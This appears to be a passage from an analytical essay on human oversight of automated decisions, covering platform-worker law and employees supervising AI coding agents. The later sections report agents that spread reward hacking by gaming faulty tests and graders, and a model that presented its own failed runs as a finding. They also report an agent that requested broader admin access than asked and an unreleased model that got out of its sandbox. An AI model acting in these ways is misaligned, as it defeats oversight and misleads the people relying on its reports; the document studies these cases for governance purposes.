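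Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. These claims are more relevant to the size of the fine than to whether the decisions were lawful, since even a short suspension stops a driver's income. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has made a final decision.

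### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

The EU's AI Act treats AI that companies use to hire, evaluate or dismiss workers as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, such as munitions that use AI.

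Neither article requires a person to make the decision. An employer could train an overseer, give her an override button and still let the software close accounts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* therefore argues that an employer can comply with both articles and still make decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

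The Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The people who oversee the software need the competence, training and authority to override it, and platforms may not punish them for doing this job. This protection would outlaw cutting the bonuses of clerks who reject too many of the software's flags.

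The directive also gives workers the right to the platform's written reasons by the day an account closure takes effect, and to a reply within two weeks if they request a review. But it doesn't require the platform to keep the account open in the meantime, so a driver could miss a rent payment before getting a reply.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli wrote the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Eurofound (2026) records that in September the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, had asked the federal government to present a bill. Unions warn that some other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to *Only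 four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the state has passed its own law to implement it. The GDPR applies directly, so a driver in Berlin can rely on Article 22 in the meantime.

### California and the UK

California's privacy agency has written the most specific test of human involvement. Its rules on automated decisions, with which businesses must comply by 1 January 2027, apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The law firm Kegler Brown sets out what a human reviewer must do for a decision to fall outside the rules:

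1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The first two conditions concern understanding, and the third is part of intervention capacity. A clerk who sees only a name and a score does not meet the second condition, because the trip records are relevant too. The company would also struggle to show that anyone had analysed those records in twenty seconds.

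Earlier drafts also covered software that substantially helped a person to decide. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the agency had exceeded its powers and that workers and consumers should be able to opt out only of decisions made without human involvement (CalChamber, 2025). After heavy lobbying from business and other groups, the agency narrowed the rules. The employment law firm Littler points out that employers can now avoid the rules entirely by giving people an adequate role in the decision.

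California lawmakers also tried to require human involvement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 7, on 13 October 2025. He shared its author's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to harmless tools, HR Dive reported. The legislature passed a new bill, SB 947, at the end of August 2026, and Newsom had until 30 September to act on it. The bill would forbid employers to rely solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. If a decision relied mainly on software, a person would have to review and corroborate it, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The reviewer would need evidence besides the software's output to do so.

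The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive. It lets companies make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. These safeguards apply only when a decision lacks "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) criticises as vague. A company might avoid the safeguards by adding a perfunctory review. Under older, stricter guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

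| Rule | Initiative | Understanding | Intervention capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person must take part in the decision, with exceptions | Reviewer must be competent, under the guidelines | Reviewer must have authority to change the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No requirement that a person decide | Overseer must know the system's limits and interpret its output | Overseer must be able to override the system |
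| Platform Work Directive | A person must decide to restrict, suspend or dismiss | Overseer must have competence and training; worker gets written reasons | Overseer may override without punishment; worker can request review |
| California privacy rules | Software may decide, but further duties then apply | Reviewer must analyse the output and other relevant information | Reviewer must have authority to change the decision |
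| UK Act of 2025 | Software may usually decide alone, with safeguards | Left undefined | Worker can ask for human intervention and contest the decision |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review. The Platform Work Directive comes closest, since it requires platforms to employ enough people for effective oversight.

### What employers object to

Employers' most obvious objection is cost. The National Law Review expects fairly senior people to conduct reviews in California, because reviewers need the authority to change decisions.

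Suppose the software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud, of whom 50 are innocent, and the company interviews each of them for half an hour. At €40 an hour for a reviewer's time, the 500 hours of interviews cost €20,000. The reviewers clear 30 of the innocent drivers, each of whom would have lost €2,000 in earnings. They also clear 20 fraudsters, each of whom costs the company €500. The interviews save drivers €60,000 and cost the company €30,000 in all.

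If only managers at €100 an hour could conduct the interviews, the company's cost would rise to €60,000 and cancel the gain. Giving authority to trained clerks would avoid this, and California's test doesn't require reviewers to be senior. Companies may skip reviews that do more good than harm because, as in this example, they pay for the interviews but the drivers receive the benefit.

Delay is a stronger objection to human review when a driver may be dangerous. If a passenger reports an assault, the platform shouldn't let the driver keep working while it gathers evidence, but a person on night duty can suspend him within minutes and investigate afterwards. If the platform suspects a driver only of inflating fares, it can withhold the disputed money and leave the account open.

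Employers can also point out that people are biased. A manager may dislike a driver's accent, while software that never receives information about accents can't react to them directly. But software can also apply an unfair rule consistently. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised couriers who missed work, because it reduced their access to shifts even if they had been ill or on strike. Experiments on hiring suggest that adding a human reviewer doesn't reliably correct for biased software, since people often copy its bias. The risk of human bias is a good reason to make reviewers record their reasons and to compare their decisions across groups of workers, but not to leave the decision to software that nobody has checked.

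Newsom's complaint about SB 7 is more persuasive for small decisions. A company shouldn't need a formal review before software reminds someone to submit a timesheet, but there is still a strong case for review when a worker could lose their job.

### Whether an explanation gives the worker control

Reviewers work for the company, so workers have looked for forms of control they can use themselves, such as a right to know how the software reached its result. In the 2023 appeal, the court ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors its software had used and how much weight each carried overall. Uber argued that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters evade detection, but the court found that these risks didn't justify withholding everything.

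By October 2023 Uber still hadn't complied with the order to explain the automated part of the decisions, so it owed two of the drivers €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, the company had only supplied more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic.

An explanation helps a driver understand a decision but does not let him change it. If he learns that detours count heavily towards the fraud score, he knows to look for proof that the road was closed, but he still needs someone who will consider that proof and can reopen his account.

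Workers can also lose the right to an explanation when a person joins the process. The Amsterdam court held that the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic covers only solely automated decisions. The lawyer Ljubiša Metikoš criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that wasn't fully automated. California's rules create a similar incentive to add human reviewers, since they don't apply to employers whose reviewers are adequate. A better rule would base the worker's right on how much the software influenced the outcome, as the Platform Work Directive does by covering decisions that software merely supported.

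### Appeals

An appeal lets the driver decide when a person must look at the case. It also brings in someone who knows what happened on the day. Green's survey of oversight policies found 19 that restricted solely automated decisions, 12 of which gave people a right to human intervention afterwards.

Appeals can use reviewers' time efficiently. Suppose that 30 of the 50 innocent drivers in the earlier example appeal, along with 90 of the 950 fraudsters. The company then has 120 cases to review instead of 1,000, and a quarter of them involve innocent drivers instead of a twentieth. At half an hour each, the reviews take 60 hours. But the other 20 innocent drivers, who may not know how to appeal or may expect to lose, get no review.

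In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas that Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey doesn't show how often platforms in general wrongly deactivate workers, but it suggests that they reverse many initial decisions after review. By then the workers may have lost income.

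### Collective bargaining

Reviews and appeals start after the company has decided what its software will look for, but workers' representatives can try to change that decision. They might negotiate a rule that the software must ignore detours on days when roads were closed, or that drivers keep earning while they appeal. Such rules would protect all drivers, including those who would never appeal. Deliveroo's couriers in Bologna needed this kind of protection, because a system that quietly offers people worse shifts produces no dismissal for a reviewer to examine.

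The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and to give workers a private channel for communicating and organising. Consultation is weaker than bargaining because a platform can listen to the objections and make the change anyway.

Representatives also need data from many drivers to spot patterns such as bias against those who work at night. In the Amsterdam cases, Uber argued that drivers who acted together to obtain their data were abusing their rights. The court rejected this argument and confirmed that unions and other groups could set up a trust to pool the data, according to TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*.

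The workers who most need collective bargaining have the least access to it. Many platform workers are officially self-employed, so a collective agreement may not cover them. The Dutch union FNV wanted the courts to treat Uber drivers as employees under the taxi industry's collective agreement. On 27 January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to classify all of the drivers as employees, Eurofound reports. Some drivers had sided with Uber because they considered themselves entrepreneurs.

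Drivers' interests can also conflict. A union might accept a stricter fraud threshold in return for higher pay, and most of its members might be better off. But the driver who went around the flood would then be more likely to lose his account, and he would still need someone to hear his case.

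## Employees who supervise AI agents

Unlike a clerk who reviews dismissals one at a time, an employee who supervises an AI agent is in charge of a job with perhaps hundreds of steps, most of which the agent chooses as it goes along. Most of the evidence about how people supervise agents comes from programmers, because coding was one of the first jobs that companies gave to agents.

### Where a person can step in

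An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task, picks a tool such as a search or a command, and uses the result to pick the next one. It continues until it finishes, gets stuck or reaches a step that needs permission.

Suppose a broadband company charges customers for a full month even if they leave halfway through. A programmer asks an agent to change the billing code so that these customers pay only for the days they used. The agent finds the code that calculates the final bill, drafts a plan, rewrites the calculation, and writes and runs tests. The programmer can influence the job at five points.

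| Point of control | In the billing job | What it mainly gives the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Charge by the day from 1 January and leave old bills alone | Initiative |
| Granting permissions | The agent may edit a copy of the code but can't open customer records or send payments | A limit on the agent's initiative |
| Approving | The programmer accepts the plan, then every command or only some | Initiative and a veto |
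| Interrupting | The programmer sees the agent changing the late-fee rules and stops it | Intervention capacity |
| Reviewing the result | The programmer reads the new code and tries some bills before release | Understanding and a last veto |

Now suppose the agent divides the monthly price by 30 in every month. A customer who pays €30 a month and leaves after 14 of February's 28 days should owe €15, but the new code charges €14. It charges a customer who leaves on 31 January €31, more than the price of a full month. The agent's tests all use April, which has 30 days, so they pass.

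Permissions wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the agent changed only what the programmer had let it change. If the programmer had to approve every command, they would see the faulty line, but among dozens of others. The mistake would be easier to catch in the agent's plan, if the plan mentions dividing by 30. The final review would catch it only if the programmer tries a month other than April instead of trusting the agent's tests. If the mistake gets through, the company can still refund the customers it overcharged.

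### Approving less and interrupting more

The main field data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse millions of interactions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and with its public programming interface. At the time, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, but they could switch on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%.

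Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn, which runs from a user's message to the agent's next stop, typically lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

In a growing share of sessions, nobody approves anything, which could mean that people are losing control. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* raises this worry in its title but finds the data more nuanced. Anthropic's own interpretation is that users stop reviewing each action and instead step in when they need to.

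The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's reading less than it appears to. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have little reason to interrupt. Once the prompts are gone, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent, so the rate could rise even if users paid no more attention. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Anthropic cautions that part of the shift towards automatic approval may just be users changing the default to suit themselves.

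The pessimistic reading is also flawed, because it assumes that approving each step was useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

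Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 5%, so asking a person to approve every step as well would have added very little.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have checked less carefully than a programmer protecting her own company's customer records would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. But Bainbridge's account of vigilance would predict the decline during a session, and the 97% figure comes from real users. Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, so its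 earlier approval figures reflect habits formed under a different default.

Users seem to be giving up control over individual steps, but much of that control was nominal. It is less clear that monitoring has replaced it, because the rate at which users interrupt agents doesn't measure how many serious mistakes they missed.

### When an agent does a day's work

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later report by Anthropic. Nobody can watch attentively for that long, so the employee has to rely more on reviewing finished work. A careful reader who can check 400 lines an hour would need five hours to review 2,000 lines of changed code, so three agents that each delivered that much a day would produce 15 hours of daily reading. As with fan-out for drones, the amount of attention each agent needs limits how many one person can supervise.

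Checking the steps one by one may not be enough either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that each step can look acceptable even when a person wouldn't have approved the whole sequence. A programmer might let an agent copy real customers' bills for a test and, an hour later, upload its test files to an outside service, without realising that the two steps together expose the bills.

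The research group Epoch AI has tested whether agents' finished work meets the standard it sets for its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt without help. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a 65% score still means a failed task, because a person has to find and fix each mistake.

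Some of those mistakes are hard to see in the finished product. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the report might well believe it. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to look at how the experiment was set up.

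*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that newer models still hadn't met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let an agent grade itself. Even at the higher score, a reviewer still has to read the whole report, and mistakes are easier to overlook when it misses 18 requirements in 100 instead of 35.

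These tasks come from one small research organisation, and agents need less checking on simpler work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. But employers may struggle to know in advance which tasks are safe to hand over. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, whose job is to measure the abilities relevant to AI research, find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

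### Agents that copy one another

Companies also run agents in teams that read and build on each other's work, so misconduct can spread from one agent to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each programming problem included one faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. An agent could honestly fail the test, report it, or cheat by writing code designed only to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

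When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of what each member had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In these teams, 94% of agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat doesn't always stop other AI agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. An employee who rejects bad code should therefore probably also remove it from the place where other agents will find it. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating too. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 others followed. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. A warning was much less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted,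 and 82% of agents still cheated.

Handing the work to a new agent may be another easy way to reduce cheating. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation. New agents that took over with only the old agents' notes cheated 39% of the time, not far above the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had the same kind of flaw, so the figures don't show how often this happens at work. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* examines a real incident in which agents probably wouldn't have found the message board where others shared tricks unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat. Cheating might therefore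 spread less easily among agents that aren't inclined to cheat.

Cheating can spread among AI agents faster than a supervisor notices it. The technology site tbreak describes a September 2026 study of 100 agents working on proofs. After the agents had solved 37 problems honestly, one agent's trick for fooling the automatic grader helped the group get the other 34 past it in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating. A supervisor who checked hourly could have missed the whole episode.

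### What OpenAI changed after its agents overstepped

OpenAI had trouble supervising its own agents in 2026. In July it disclosed that a model built for long tasks had taken actions that its staff didn't want and that its tests before deployment hadn't caught. It paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one got out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

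In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing to train frontier AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

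The company also built a central stop system for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the stop system fails, the output also stops. This is the safer default for research, where a false alarm means only some lost work.

The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the time condition. If monitoring takes five minutes to raise an alarm and an employee takes ten to understand it and decide, the agent runs for more than 15 minutes before it stops. The system also wouldn't help the broadband company's programmer, who needs a stop button for her own agents.

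### Four approval policies and what they cost

Suppose the billing job takes 200 steps, and two of them are hard to undo: releasing the new code, which will send out bills, and deleting the old price table.

| Policy | Employee's time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 200 approvals at 15 seconds, or 50 minutes per job | People stop reading |
| Approve only irreversible steps | Two approvals at five minutes, or 10 minutes per job | Somebody has to identify those steps correctly |
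| Limit permissions | A few hours to set up, then more whenever the work changes | The agent can still make mistakes within its limits |
| Sample finished work | Two hours for one job in ten, or 12 minutes per job on average | Nine jobs in ten go out unread |

Approving every step takes employees the most time and, judging by Anthropic's experiment, catches little. Employees also can't keep up with the number of agents this way. Stewart's upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) is that nearly 2 billion could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

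Approving only irreversible steps leaves the programmer enough time to think about each one, but the list of such steps is easy to get wrong. Releasing a new version of the billing code could send out 50,000 wrong bills that nobody can unsend, yet the release may look reversible because engineers can restore the earlier version in minutes. Claude Code's automatic check is a version of this policy in which software blocks the steps it classifies as too risky. In the test, it let through 11% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

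Permissions limit what an agent can do even when nobody is watching. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. An automatic check detected the mismatch, but even without the check, an agent that lacked permission to grant such roles couldn't have done it. Permissions do need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. When that becomes tiresome, people tend to give the agent more access than it needs.

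Sampling is better at measuring mistakes than at preventing them. If 15 of a company's 300 jobs in a month contain a serious fault and it reviews 30 at random, it will find one or two of them on average, and none in about one month in five. A clean sample is even less reassuring because a single accepted cheat could spread through a team the day after the review.

*Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a summary of the company's field study, says the company advises policymakers to focus on enabling people to intervene and to avoid rigid controls. Anthropic sells agents, so this advice serves its interests, but the evidence against requiring approval of every step is fairly strong. The broadband company would do better to keep the agent on a copy of the code and spend the programmer's time on the plan, a few test bills of her own and the release. Users' readiness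 to reject plans suggests that people exercise judgement when the question matters.

### When the pace leaves no time for review

Suppose the programmer's manager expects her to finish six agent jobs in an eight-hour day, but properly reviewing each one takes two hours, or twelve hours in total. She skims the billing change, sees that the tests pass and approves it. In February, thousands of customers get wrong bills.

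The company owes those customers correct bills no matter who made the mistake. Inside the company, blaming only the programmer would make her a moral crumple zone, since the manager set the quota. But she is still partly to blame, because she could have tried one February bill in a minute and told the manager that she was approving code she hadn't read. Even if the tight schedule excuses a shallow review, she shouldn't have recorded it as a full one. Baum and colleagues would also expect her to explain what the agent did, since she set it to work.

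The manager may not have known that the quota was unreasonable. If the programmer approves every job quickly, the work comes back on time and the quota looks reasonable. The company could log how long each review took and what the reviewer tried. A manager who then saw that the programmer had spent four minutes on 2,000 lines, and kept the quota anyway, would be responsible for the next mistake.

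Blaming the agent's developer would be reasonable if the developer had concealed a known fault. It is much less reasonable if the developer advised people to review high-stakes changes and the company set a pace that made review impossible.

The programmer also has less protection than some other overseers, because the Platform Work Directive's ban on punishing overseers doesn't cover her when she holds back billing code until she has read it. She can safely use her veto only if her manager will let her miss the quota.
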